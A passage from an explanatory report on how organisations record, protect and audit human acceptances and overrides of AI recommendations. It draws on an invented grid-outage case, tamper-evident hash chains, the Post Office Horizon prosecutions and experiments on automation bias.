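If the record omits the dispatcher's reason for the override, reviewers cannot tell a well-founded doubt about a switch from habit, distrust of the software or a misreading of the screen. So the company could not fairly commend or retrain the dispatcher. The provider also would not learn from the record that the assistant has no data on whether switches work.

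A record can have every field filled in and still be false. Brandes tested automatic checks on 164 deliberately damaged versions of three invented records. A standard check of the record's format caught every deletion of a required section but none of the other defects, such as an empty answer or a citation of evidence that the record did not list. Further checks can catch many of those other defects, but a false record can pass all of them. An investigator has to compare the dispatcher's stated reason with something the dispatcher doesn't control, such as the technician's account.

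### Acceptances and decisions not to act

The record should explain why a person accepted the AI's advice as well as why they overrode it. If only overrides require an explanation, the record will lack explanations for cases in which a person followed bad advice, which investigators need to study automation bias. Overriding also becomes more work than accepting. A tired dispatcher who can accept a split with one click but must type a paragraph to reject it has a reason to accept it regardless of the state of the grid.

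Organisations also need records of acceptances to interpret overrides. Forty rejected splits in a month are 80% of the assistant's proposals if it made 50, but less than 1% if it made 5,000. Even then, frequent corrections do not prove good oversight, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns, and an organisation should also review individual cases, the reasons for rejection and the time people spent.

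Inaction is harder to record because no click marks it. The software can create an entry when the time for a response runs out, for example "no response by 14:12". Together with the display and workload fields, this entry would help reviewers tell a deliberate wait from a missed alert. A "wait" button would make the difference clearer. *AOS* treats the absence of a human decision-maker as a failure that designers should plan for, with a time limit followed by another approver, a safe fallback or an end to the task.

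### Coded reasons and free text

A dispatcher can choose a reason from a list in a second or two, and the company can count how often each reason is chosen. If "equipment condition" accounts for a third of all rejections, the provider knows to investigate how the system handles equipment condition. But a list contains only the reasons its designers thought of, and people in a hurry may pick the first one or "other". Free text can include the details needed to check a reason, such as the switch, the substation and the date of the test.

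People often fill free-text boxes without giving that detail. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain why they restrict a user's content, and Brandes examined 25 of these explanations from 25 platforms. In 18, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, and on a stricter reading the number rose to 24. A language model graded the explanations and Brandes checked the grades, with no independent human coder. Platforms also write these explanations for users and regulators, so dispatchers might do better or worse.

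Describing a change is also different from justifying it. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) includes a sample refund case history in which a reviewer overrides an AI system's draft, and the override is recorded as "tone + credit change". The entry shows what the reviewer changed but not what was wrong with the original credit.

Anyone who expects blame also has an incentive to write defensively. A doctor who enters "clinical judgement" for every override gives a reason that nobody can easily refute or use. Some people go further and alter the data. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 professionals who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. One respondent had seen people make mass changes to data to meet their performance targets, then undo the changes after the audit.

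Recording when each reason was entered helps guard against reasons people invent after learning the outcome. Brandes borrows a rule from American administrative law: a public agency may later elaborate on the reason it gave for a decision but may not add a new one. In the grid case, the operator's code "equipment condition" dates from 14:03:25 and the text from 14:41, half an hour after the line tripped. The text elaborates on the code, so it is more credible than it would be alone. Entering a quick code at the time and a short text soon afterwards also suits a control room, because operators shouldn't be typing explanations while a line overheats.

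### Judging before and after seeing the advice

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which lists conditions for effective human review, requires reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. Otherwise, when a radiologist sees the AI's mark on a head scan and reports a haemorrhage, the record cannot show whether they would have found it without the mark. Recording the first judgement also lets an organisation count how often reviewers and the machine disagreed and how often reviewers then changed their minds. If the radiologist first wrote "no haemorrhage" and changed the report after seeing the mark, an investigator can ask what persuaded them.

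The second judgement still matters because it is the one that affects the patient, and a record of only the first would omit the AI's influence. Committing to an answer in advance takes time and may make some people slower to accept good advice. It suits scans or benefit claims better than a grid overload, where the assistant's alert may be the first sign of trouble. A hospital could ask for the earlier judgement in a random sample of cases and still learn how much its radiologists depend on the tool.

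### The interaction-trace gap

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), turns the lack of human data into a legal argument. It claims that inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI systems share high-risk work. Many serious failures, on this view, come from confusion about roles, poor delegation, or misunderstandings that nobody repairs. The paper calls the missing information the interaction-trace gap and proposes a minimum schema, meaning a set list of fields, to close it:

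- **Authority transitions:** when control over the decision passes from one party to another.
- **Declared and observed role:** what the AI system is supposed to do, and what it does in practice.
- **Oversight checkpoints:** the points at which a person reviews its work.
- **Repair episodes:** occasions when someone corrects a misunderstanding.
- **Grounding signals:** in research on conversation, signs that both sides understand the same thing.
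- **Final decision ownership:** who made the decision in the end.

The second item adds most to the grid record. The assistant's declared role is to advise, but if dispatchers accepted 99% of its recommended splits within two seconds, it would in practice be making the decisions, and nobody could tell this from a single record. The repair and grounding items could cover cases where a dispatcher asks which busbar the assistant means and gets a correction.

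As evidence, the paper compares its schema with other proposals and applies it to an artificial hiring workflow and to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case about wrong advice from an airline's chatbot. Neither example is a field trial, so we don't know whether busy staff would produce such records reliably or whether investigators would reach better conclusions with them.

The legal claim is also open to dispute, because Article 12 leaves providers much choice. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) stresses that logging is a separate duty from the human oversight that Article 14 requires. A provider could agree that interaction data would be useful but deny that Article 12 requires them.

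### When a record can establish a finding

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, reads the law more cautiously. A bare log may satisfy Article 12 but still not show that effective oversight was possible, so Janssen treats Article 14 as the stronger basis for richer records. The report's main contribution is an evidentiary-adequacy criterion, which a record must meet before it can settle a question of fact.

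The criterion covers yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether a human could have intervened. Whether a system is fair or robust falls outside it. A record answers a question if some procedure that uses only the record gives the correct answer in every case the question covers. For this, Janssen argues, the record needs both:

- a typing, which assigns the recorded events to the legal category in question;
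- the relation on which the answer depends, such as who had authority, where information came from, or whether a permission was still valid.

Two imaginary afternoons in the control room show why. Both produce the same short log, with a recommendation at 14:02:10, a rejection at 14:03:25 and a trip at 14:09. On one afternoon, the dispatcher could have had the split approved and completed in time. On the other, the supervisor was out of reach and the dispatcher had no authority to proceed alone. Someone who has only the log cannot tell whether the dispatcher could have chosen the split, even with thousands of similar entries.

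To establish whether a human was able to intervene, Janssen requires evidence of authority and of a usable window of time at the point of decision. The short log is enough for part of this, since the dispatcher did reject the advice and give a different order. Fields in the completed record are needed to establish whether the dispatcher could also have chosen the split. The supervisor who had to approve the split was in the room, and the window of 9 minutes and 48 seconds was long enough. The relation is therefore present, and the dispatcher appears to have been able to intervene.

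The record does not, however, label Dispatcher 17 as the person the company had assigned to oversee the assistant under the AI Act, or the rejection as a use of the power to override under Article 14. The company would have to add both labels. The record also contains the dispatcher's doubt about the switch but no measurement of its condition. An investigator could therefore establish that the dispatcher had the authority and the time to order the split, but not whether the switch would have moved or the split would have worked.

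Janssen presents the criterion as necessary but not sufficient. A record that meets it may still be false or incomplete, and it cannot settle whether rejecting the split was reasonable. A sceptic could add that the criterion means little more than that nobody can use a record to answer questions about what it leaves out. Janssen acknowledges that the criterion may be trivial and has designed an experiment to test this. Three panels of experts would judge the same cases, one using an action log, one using a log that also traces where information came from, and one using a record with both typing and relations. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions that depend on relations, the criterion would be false or trivial. In July 2026 Janssen had not yet recruited the panels.

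### The burden of recording and the surveillance of workers

The grid record has 12 fields for a decision that took little more than a minute. The dispatcher had to enter only two of them, the coded reason and the text, because the control room's systems could supply the rest. Automation also creates very large files. In Bern, MedLog produced 223,840 records for 212 patients in 114 days, about a thousand per patient.

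The effects on staff are harder to remove through automation. In a survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 58 of the 100 respondents agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 considered the changes positive. Some described colleagues who became more careful. But 23 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade the recording, and some mentioned colleagues who became depressed or less active. Chappidi and colleagues recruited respondents online and asked about many kinds of algorithmic systems, so the figures are a poor guide to how dispatchers or doctors would behave.

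Together, the identity, timing and workload fields record someone's shift minute by minute. A manager could use them to rank dispatchers by speed or to penalise those who override most, which would encourage the uncritical acceptance that oversight is supposed to prevent. Only 18% of respondents to Chappidi and colleagues' survey agreed that reuse of the data was a concern. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) reports an average trust rating of 4.4 out of 5 among municipal staff whose warning system logged every recommendation. But those logs covered the time, the model version and the data sources, so the rating is weak evidence of how people feel about records of their own conduct.

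*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends limits on how an organisation may use the records, role-based access, retention rules, and a way to extract only the evidence that a dispute requires. A pseudonym such as "Dispatcher 17" is one such measure if the company keeps the list of names separately and opens it only for an investigation. It offers less protection in a small control room, where colleagues know who was on shift. A ban on using the records to compare individual performance would protect staff better there, if someone enforces it.

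Organisations can also match the detail of their records to the risk. MedLog uses compact records for general monitoring and detailed traces for cases that someone may need to reconstruct. An organisation can collect the detailed traces at random, after a major update or when a risk threshold is crossed. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes three tiers: timing data for every event, fuller context for a sample of events above a threshold, and a complete record for high-stakes decisions. The complete record includes a group of fields for human overrides, which Solozobov found missing from the closest existing format. Solozobov used published benchmarks for secure logging to test whether computers could keep up with the scheme, but these benchmarks can't show whether people would keep up with it too.

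Tiers are difficult to apply because an organisation must choose one before it knows which decisions will cause harm. The grid company could keep a full record of every recommendation for a week, and for longer if a dispatcher overrides the assistant or a line trips. That works when failures appear within minutes. But the harm from a missed tumour can surface much later, so a hospital would have to keep detailed records of thousands of uneventful acceptances for years, or accept being unable to explain some of its worst mistakes.

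## How can anyone trust the record?

Even a complete record is little use to an investigator if the people under investigation could have rewritten it. In the invented grid outage, the dispatcher might want to go back and enter a better reason for rejecting the busbar split. The grid company might want to hide how many alarms it had left one person to handle, and the provider might want to remove signs that its forecast was wrong. An intruder who had tampered with the assistant would want to erase the traces. The company and the provider could also leave the record intact but refuse to hand it over.

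### Rights, clocks and storage

The simplest defence is to divide control of the log. The dispatcher's software can add entries but can't change or delete them. The administrators who maintain the storage can't write entries in a dispatcher's name. Deleting anything takes two people from different departments, and the system logs the deletion. This prevents casual tampering, but colleagues can collude, and a small company may give one administrator full access because someone has to repair the system at night.

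The machines' clocks must also agree. Suppose the assistant's clock runs 90 seconds ahead of the dispatcher's workstation clock. The assistant then stamps its 14:02:10 recommendation as 14:03:40. If the dispatcher rejects it at 14:03:25, the record shows the rejection 15 seconds before the recommendation. Synchronising both machines with the same time source prevents this, and regularly logging any remaining difference lets an investigator correct for it.

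Append-only storage accepts new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be overwritten. If a dispatcher types 600 MW instead of 60, they add the correction as a new entry, and both remain visible. On ordinary disks, however, only software enforces this rule, and whoever controls the machine can switch it off. Hashes can reveal such tampering.

### How a hash chain reveals an edit

A hash is a short code computed from data, and it has the same length however large the data are. With a good hash function, changing even one letter of a record produces a very different code, so the changed record no longer matches its original hash. SHA-256, a widely used function, has 2^256 possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records that share one.

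In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the previous hash and the new record. A toy version starts with a hash of zero. For each new record, it multiplies the previous hash by 17, adds the number in the record, and keeps the last three digits.

| Entry | Number in the record | Original hash | Hash after someone changes 60 to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecast loading after the split | 91 | 091 | 091 |
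| 2. Cut in generation, in MW | 60 | 607 | 627 |
| 3. Loading at 14:08 | 103 | 422 | 762 |

Suppose the dispatcher later worries that a 60 MW cut looks too small and changes the logged figure to 80 MW. Anyone who recalculates the second hash gets 627, while the log still contains 607. If the dispatcher replaces 607 with 627, the third hash no longer matches, because 17 × 627 + 103 ends in 762 and the log contains 422. The dispatcher would have to recalculate every later hash up to the newest one.

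The toy function is far too weak for real use. It has only a thousand possible codes, so a forger could change 60 to 1,060 and still get 607. SHA-256 prevents this, but someone with full control of the log could still recalculate the whole chain, which takes a computer very little time.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is an inefficient way to prove that one record belongs to a large log. To check an early entry against the newest hash, an auditor has to obtain every record in between and recalculate the hashes. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, called the root.

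A log of 1,048,576 records needs 20 rounds of pairing, because 1,048,576 is 2²⁰. To prove that one record belongs to the log, the company supplies the record and the 20 hashes it was paired with, one from each round. The auditor hashes the record, combines the result with the first of the 20, combines that result with the second, and so on. If the final result equals the root, the record was in the log. A hospital could prove this way that one patient's record is genuine without showing the auditor anyone else's.

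*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, software that records AI agents' actions on a user's own computer in a Merkle tree. In a log of 10,000 entries, the proof that an entry is in the log took up 448 bytes, or 14 hashes of 32 bytes each. Doubling the log would add only one more hash. The tree can also be used to prove that yesterday's log is the unaltered beginning of today's. The median action took under 1.3 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a control room where an AI makes a few recommendations an hour. Zhang tested PunkGo without outside evaluators, and its code has not been verified with a machine-checked proof.

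### Why an outsider must hold the latest hash

PunkGo's guarantees hold against the AI agents, but Zhang does not extend them to anyone with root access, meaning full administrative control of the computer. Someone with root access can stop the software, edit the stored records and rebuild the tree so that every hash matches again. The grid company has that power over its own log, and so does the provider if it runs the assistant as an online service. A regulator or court most needs to be able to check these two parties.

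The company can address this by sending the latest hash, or the root of the tree, to somebody it doesn't control, such as the regulator or a commercial time-stamping service. The recipient learns nothing about the records from the hash. If the company had deposited 422 in the toy example, an edited chain ending in 762 wouldn't match the deposit, even if someone had recalculated the chain carefully.

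The company could tamper with a record unnoticed until it next deposits a hash. With hourly deposits, someone could rewrite the 14:03:25 rejection until 15:00. With weekly deposits, they would have days to find out what the investigators were asking about. The company could also keep two logs and show a different one to each outsider. In Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that identify websites, outsiders compare the roots they receive to detect this. PunkGo can export its roots for such comparisons but does not yet do the comparing.

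### What an intact chain cannot prove

An entry may have been false from the start even if nobody has altered it, and a hash chain would preserve the mistake. In *Evidence from computers*, Mason quotes a bank customer who bought a fish supper in Girvan, Scotland. His bank statement placed him in a café with a similar name in Devon, 450 miles away.

A chain can't prove that it contains everything either. If someone removes an entry after a hash has gone to an outsider, the chain exposes the removal, but an event that was never logged leaves no gap. PunkGo records every action that passes through its own controls, but other actions can go unrecorded. To find omissions, an auditor needs a source outside the log. The telephone system, for example, would have its own record of the dispatcher's 32-second call to substation B.

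The dispatcher's real motive is harder to establish. A deposited hash could show that the code "equipment condition" was in the log before 15:00, so nobody invented it a week later for the inquiry. But it couldn't rule out that at 14:03 the dispatcher was simply annoyed by an assistant that had been wrong all morning, and wasn't thinking about the switch.

### Why rerunning the model may give a different answer

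An investigator who doubts the log often can't check it by feeding the same measurements into the assistant again. Even if nobody has tampered with anything, the assistant may not recommend the split a second time, because many generative models choose partly at random among likely outputs. Recording the random seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices, removes some of this variation.

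Rounding can also make a model produce different outputs from the same input. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the computer first adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, the total rounds to 101. Large models spread millions of additions across many processors, and the order can vary with the hardware or with how many other requests the server is handling. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied actions ranks first. In a language model, one changed word also affects every word after it.

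The model itself may also no longer be available. Piernot notes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that providers update or replace hosted models, and that an unchanged model can behave differently as its inputs and the software around it change. Companies that connect to an AI service often log what went in and what came out, but not the other things needed to explain the result: which version of the model ran, how the company had configured and prompted it, which documents it drew on, what cut-off values applied, and how other software turned the raw output into what the user saw.

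The company therefore has to store the original output exactly as it appeared, along with the items on that list. A hash alone isn't enough, because it can confirm a copy of the output but can't recreate a lost one. If the provider has kept version 3.2, reruns can still show whether the advice was typical of the system, as it would be if 97 of 100 reruns recommended the split. If only 40 did, the provider would have to explain why the screen showed a confidence of 0.82.

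### The Horizon cases

The British Post Office prosecuted people based on records that the accused could not inspect and others could change. The records came from Horizon, an accounting system that the Post Office introduced in 1999 in its branches, many of them run by self-employed sub-postmasters. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing. According to the BBC's *All Post Office Horizon victims entitled to free legal advice*, prosecutors brought cases against more than 900 sub-postmasters.

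The law of England and Wales had recently become more favourable to such prosecutions. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer's statement to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected its accuracy. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997. Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. If the defence shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it was not. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that the Post Office argued for repeal during the Law Commission's consultation.

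Formally, this is only a starting assumption, but Mason argues that in practice it reversed the burden of proof, because defendants had to explain why a computer they did not control was wrong. A sub-postmaster could see the shortfall on the branch terminal but not the error reports at Fujitsu, which built and maintained Horizon.

In 2019, the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office*, a civil case brought by sub-postmasters, that Fujitsu's staff could also insert, change or delete branch data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Sir Wyn Williams, the chair of the public inquiry, published the first volume of his findings in July 2025. He concluded that the Post Office kept treating data from the original version of Horizon as accurate, even though some of its senior employees knew, or should have known, that the system could make errors.

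A tamper-evident log would have solved part of this. If each branch had received the latest hash every evening, a sub-postmaster could have shown that someone had later changed the day's accounts. The hash would not have exposed a bug that wrote a false shortfall, because the false figure would have been the original one. The defence needed the error reports and an expert who could read them to expose that kind of bug.

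People disagree about how much the presumption itself is to blame. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and points out that no change to the presumption can stop a party from misleading a court. But the ministry accepts that a change could help defendants question computer evidence and put more of the burden on whoever supplies it. Probable Futures, a group of academics who responded to the ministry, wants software developers and prosecutors to be required to prove that a system is reliable. The case for the presumption is mostly practical, because computers produce evidence in a huge number of prosecutions and proving that each computer worked could delay them all.

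### The law on computer evidence since Horizon

Between January and April 2025, the ministry asked for evidence on reform. It proposed to cover what software generates, including AI output, and to leave out what a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. The reform would therefore cover the assistant's forecast of 91%. Whether it would cover the log entry for the dispatcher's click is less clear, since software wrote the entry but a person's action caused it. In September 2026 the ministry was still promising to publish a summary of the responses.

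Members of the House of Lords tried to move faster with an amendment that would have abolished the presumption. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces the amendment, under which courts could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew it on 10 March 2026. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, had the impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. He also cited a letter in which the minister described stricter regimes abroad, such as France's, where digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered.

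The other route had produced little by early October 2026. In May, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) had an agenda item on computer evidence and on encouraging compliance with the existing conditions for admitting it. In June the committee made *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October. They do not change Part 20, the hearsay part, to which the agenda item belonged, so the presumption appears to stand.

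American rule-makers have also hesitated. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) discusses a proposed Rule 707, under which federal judges would screen machine-generated output before trial much as they do expert testimony. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee revised the proposal and postponed a recommendation pending further study.

### Who holds the evidence

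In the Lords debate, Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a computer error could make a case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. Organisations that use AI can face a similar problem. Piernot observes that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs. The company that uses the system, its software supplier, the cloud host and the developer of the underlying model may each hold part of that evidence.

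In the grid case, the regulator would question the grid company. The company has the dispatcher's reason, the staffing records and perhaps a copy of what appeared on the screen. If the assistant runs on the provider's servers, the provider has the model version, the settings and the intermediate results. The provider also has good reason to be careful about releasing anything that suggests a fault. A court can order disclosure, but usually only after a dispute has begun, and by then an ordinary software update may have replaced the model version and settings used at the time.

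The company can reduce this risk through the contract it signs before using the assistant. It could require the provider to export a full record of each recommendation as it is made, to keep old model versions for a fixed period, and to preserve everything when the company reports an outage. Smaller deployers may lack the bargaining power to get such terms. A provider can legitimately object that handing its model over to a customer would expose trade secrets, but this objection is weaker when an independent expert examines the model under a duty of confidence.

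The person whose conduct is in question must also have access to the record. A dispatcher who faces dismissal because of the log should be able to read the entries about the disputed decision, check them against a hash held outside the company, and have an expert examine the system that produced them. Otherwise, even if the log is cryptographically protected, the dispatcher would struggle to challenge it, much as the sub-postmasters struggled to challenge the Horizon records used against them.

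### Keeping records and deleting personal data

An unalterable log can conflict with data-protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may keep personal data only as long as its purposes require, and people can ask it to erase data about them. It can refuse in some cases, including when it needs the data to comply with a legal obligation or handle legal claims. The grid company could therefore refuse to erase an entry during the AI Act's minimum retention period, or while a lawsuit over the outage was likely. Once neither reason applies, it needs another justification for keeping the dispatcher's identity.

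Hashing alone does not make personal data anonymous, which is a problem for some designs that delete the data and keep only its hash so that the chain can still be verified. If a company has 200 dispatchers and the log contains the hash of a name, anyone with the staff list can hash all 200 names and find the match. Even an eight-digit patient number has only 100 million possible values, which an ordinary computer can try within minutes. European data-protection authorities therefore classed hashing as pseudonymisation in a 2014 joint opinion, which means that hashed data generally still counts as personal data.

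A better design adds a long random number, called a salt, to the personal data before hashing and stores both outside the chain. The chain contains only the salted hash. When the data is due for deletion, the company destroys it and the salt. Nobody can then test guesses against the hash, and every link in the chain remains valid. The company must also destroy all backup copies. Other details in the entry, such as the shift and the control room, may still identify the person.

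Whether this counts as erasure in law is less certain. The French data-protection authority, CNIL, said in its 2018 guidance on blockchains that destroying the secret behind such a hash comes close to the effect of erasure, but it did not treat the two as identical. The argument for accepting this as erasure is strong if nobody can realistically link the remaining hash to a person. Merely replacing names with unsalted hashes, however, does not satisfy a deletion request.

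Deleting records too early can also harm people. Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used an accounting program called Capture. Lord Beamish told the Lords that when he first raised the faults in Capture, the Post Office had no information on the system, so campaigners and former users had to piece the details together. The Post Office now opposes appeals against convictions from that period. Flinders reported in June 2026, in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, that one reason is that nobody can be sure how far those prosecutions relied on evidence from Capture. A grid company or hospital could lower the risk of such a dispute by suspending deletion as soon as someone contests a decision, and by notifying the people named in its records before the normal retention period ends.

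## How are recommendations and overrides audited, and what have studies found?

A grid company with records it can trust can easily calculate its override rate, the share of the assistant's recommendations that its dispatchers reject. The rate shows little about whether the overrides help, because it doesn't take into account who was right. It is still a tempting measure of oversight because nobody has to make that judgment.

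### Two operators with the same override rate

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. Operators A and B each review all 1,000 and override 100, so both have an override rate of 10%.

| | Operator A | Operator B | No human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 20 | 90 | 0 |
| Wrong recommendations left in place | 20 | 90 | 100 |
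| Final errors | 40 | 180 | 100 |

The last row assumes that overriding a wrong recommendation corrects it and that overriding a right one creates an error. A leaves 20 errors in place and adds 20. B leaves 90 and adds 90, which is worse than the 100 errors there would be with no human. B does no better than someone who rejects every tenth recommendation without reading it, since that would, on average, override 10 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 90 of the 900 right ones.

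The assumption rarely holds exactly. A dispatcher who rejects a bad busbar split may instead cut generation in a way that is just as bad, and one who rejects a good split may find an alternative that works equally well. If only half of A's 80 justified overrides led to the right action, A would finish with 80 errors instead of 40. Some errors also do more harm than others. A radiologist who wrongly rejects "no haemorrhage" may order an unnecessary second scan, while one who wrongly accepts it may send home a patient who is bleeding.

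Tracking the override rate over time doesn't help much either, because a fall may mean that the AI has improved or that the dispatchers have stopped checking. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave American caseworkers suggestions from simulated chatbots that were right between 53% and 100% of the time. Caseworkers reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their agreement did not differ significantly with the chatbot's quality, so the agreement rates alone could not have distinguished the worst chatbot from the perfect one.

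### Drawing and reviewing a sample

An auditor therefore has to find out which recommendations were wrong, usually by reviewing a random sample. The sample must include accepted recommendations. Overrides attract attention because the disagreement is visible, but auditing only overrides would miss the 90 wrong recommendations that B accepted.

Suppose the auditor draws 150 of B's 900 acceptances and 50 of B's 100 overrides. On average, 15 of the sampled acceptances and 45 of the sampled overrides will be mistakes. Each sampled acceptance represents six acceptances and each sampled override represents two overrides, so the auditor estimates 15 × 6 + 45 × 2 = 180 errors, which matches the table. Adding the 15 and the 45 without this scaling would give too much weight to the overrides.

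Reviewers should first see only the information the operator had at the time, without the AI's advice, the operator's decision or the outcome, and write down what they would have done. A reviewer who sees the advice is open to the same automation bias as the operator, and one who knows that a power line tripped will tend to judge the dispatcher more harshly. Two reviewers can work separately, with a third to settle disagreements. Afterwards, they can use the display and timing records to judge whether a careful person could have spotted the problem in the time available.

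Auditors can also insert cases in which they have deliberately made the advice wrong. Airport security has long used a version of this, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then shows the screener whether they found them. A grid company can run such tests in a simulator, and a hospital can run them on archived scans. Giving false advice in live care would be dangerous unless someone intercepted the resulting decision before it affected the patient.

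Seeded errors also need to occur at a realistic rate, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the images, and 30% when they appeared in one image in a hundred. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, three of the 12 recommendations each clinician received were deliberately wrong. An audit with that error rate may overestimate how well an operator catches errors that normally appear once a week.

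To compare operators fairly, an auditor should use similar cases or, where possible, assign cases at random, because a dispatcher who works stormy nights will face harder decisions than a colleague who works quiet mornings. The direction of an override also matters to the people affected. Two groups of benefit claimants could have the same override rate even if officials override in favour of one group and against the other.

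### What a sample without errors can prove

Suppose reviewers check 150 randomly chosen acceptances and find no missed errors. If the true share of wrong acceptances is p, the chance of drawing 150 correct ones is (1 − p)^150. This chance is 22% if p is 1%, about 5% if p is 2%, and less than 0.05% if p is 5%. Finding no errors is therefore consistent with a 1% error rate but hard to reconcile with a 5% rate.

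When a sample contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the rate at which such a sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for n cases the bound is about 3/n. This shortcut, called the rule of three, gives 3/150, or 2%, for 150 cases.

If a hospital accepts 50,000 AI recommendations a year, an upper bound of 2% means it could still miss up to 1,000 errors. To lower the bound to 0.1%, reviewers would need to check 3,000 cases without finding a missed error. A single missed error among the 150 cases would raise the bound to just over 3%.

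The rule also holds only if reviewers notice every error. If they notice only four in five, the bound rises from 2% to 2.5%. The bound for the whole sample also doesn't apply to each part of it. If only 15 of the 150 cases came from night shifts, the auditor could rule out only error rates above about 18% at night. To get a tighter bound for night shifts, or for one group of patients, a hospital has to draw a larger sample from them.

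### The outcome of the option nobody took

Instead of asking reviewers, an organisation might wait to see how things turned out, but often it will see only the outcome of the option that was chosen. After the dispatcher rejected the split, nobody could observe what it would have done. In a 2017 paper, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem, in which the decision itself determines which outcomes can be observed.

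Bail is the standard example. Suppose a risk tool recommends releasing 1,000 defendants, and judges override it and detain 200 of them. Of the 800 people released, 80 fail to appear in court. If the 200 detainees were similar, about 20 would have failed to appear, and the judges detained 180 people needlessly. But the judges may have noticed warning signs that the tool lacked, and 150 of the detainees would have failed to appear. The court's records are equally consistent with both possibilities, because they don't show what the detainees would have done if released.

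Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences between judges to get around part of the problem. If a court assigns cases roughly at random, a lenient judge releases many people whom a stricter colleague would have detained. The lenient judge's cases show how such people tend to behave after release. The method doesn't help with defendants whom every judge detains.

Researchers can also use outcomes that are recorded regardless of the decision. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a field experiment on a child protection algorithm, used data from the Colorado Hospital Association. Hospitals treat injured children whether or not a caseworker has investigated the family. These records are still incomplete, because some injured children never reach a hospital.

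Random assignment can show whether people with access to a tool get better results than people without it. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, evaluated 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors received a risk score along with the usual case records, foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and later maltreatment referrals fell. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. These results are encouraging evidence for giving supervisors a score and leaving them discretion, but an average effect cannot show when supervisors were right to depart from the score.

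### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Experimenters can avoid selective labels by choosing cases with known answers. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly with doctors, and deliberately gave some participants wrong advice.

Gosciak and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about eligibility. A control group of 31 had no chatbot and got 49% right. Chatbots that were at least 96% accurate raised this by 27 percentage points.

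On the 35 questions for which the researchers had prepared wrong suggestions, caseworkers without a chatbot got 38% right. A wrong suggestion lowered this by 18 percentage points, while a correct one raised it to 73%. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, where accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%, so many caseworkers gave up answers they would otherwise have got right. They also rejected good advice, answering only 65% of the hard questions correctly even when every suggestion was correct. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), which helps explain how they could both accept wrong suggestions and reject correct ones.

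*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hiding doubtful predictions keeps them from misleading people. The study gave 259 clinicians cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes that need different treatments. Where the AI's prediction was wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time after seeing the prediction. When they instead saw a message that the model had deferred to them, accuracy rose only to 55%.

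Mistakes also shifted toward undertreatment. Without AI, clinicians failed to give 31% of the treatments patients needed. When the model deferred, they failed to give 42%, perhaps because some took the lack of a recommendation to mean that the patient did not have the condition. An auditor should therefore treat "no recommendation" as something the operator saw and may have reacted to. All the clinicians worked through the cases without AI first, so tiredness may account for a little of the difference.

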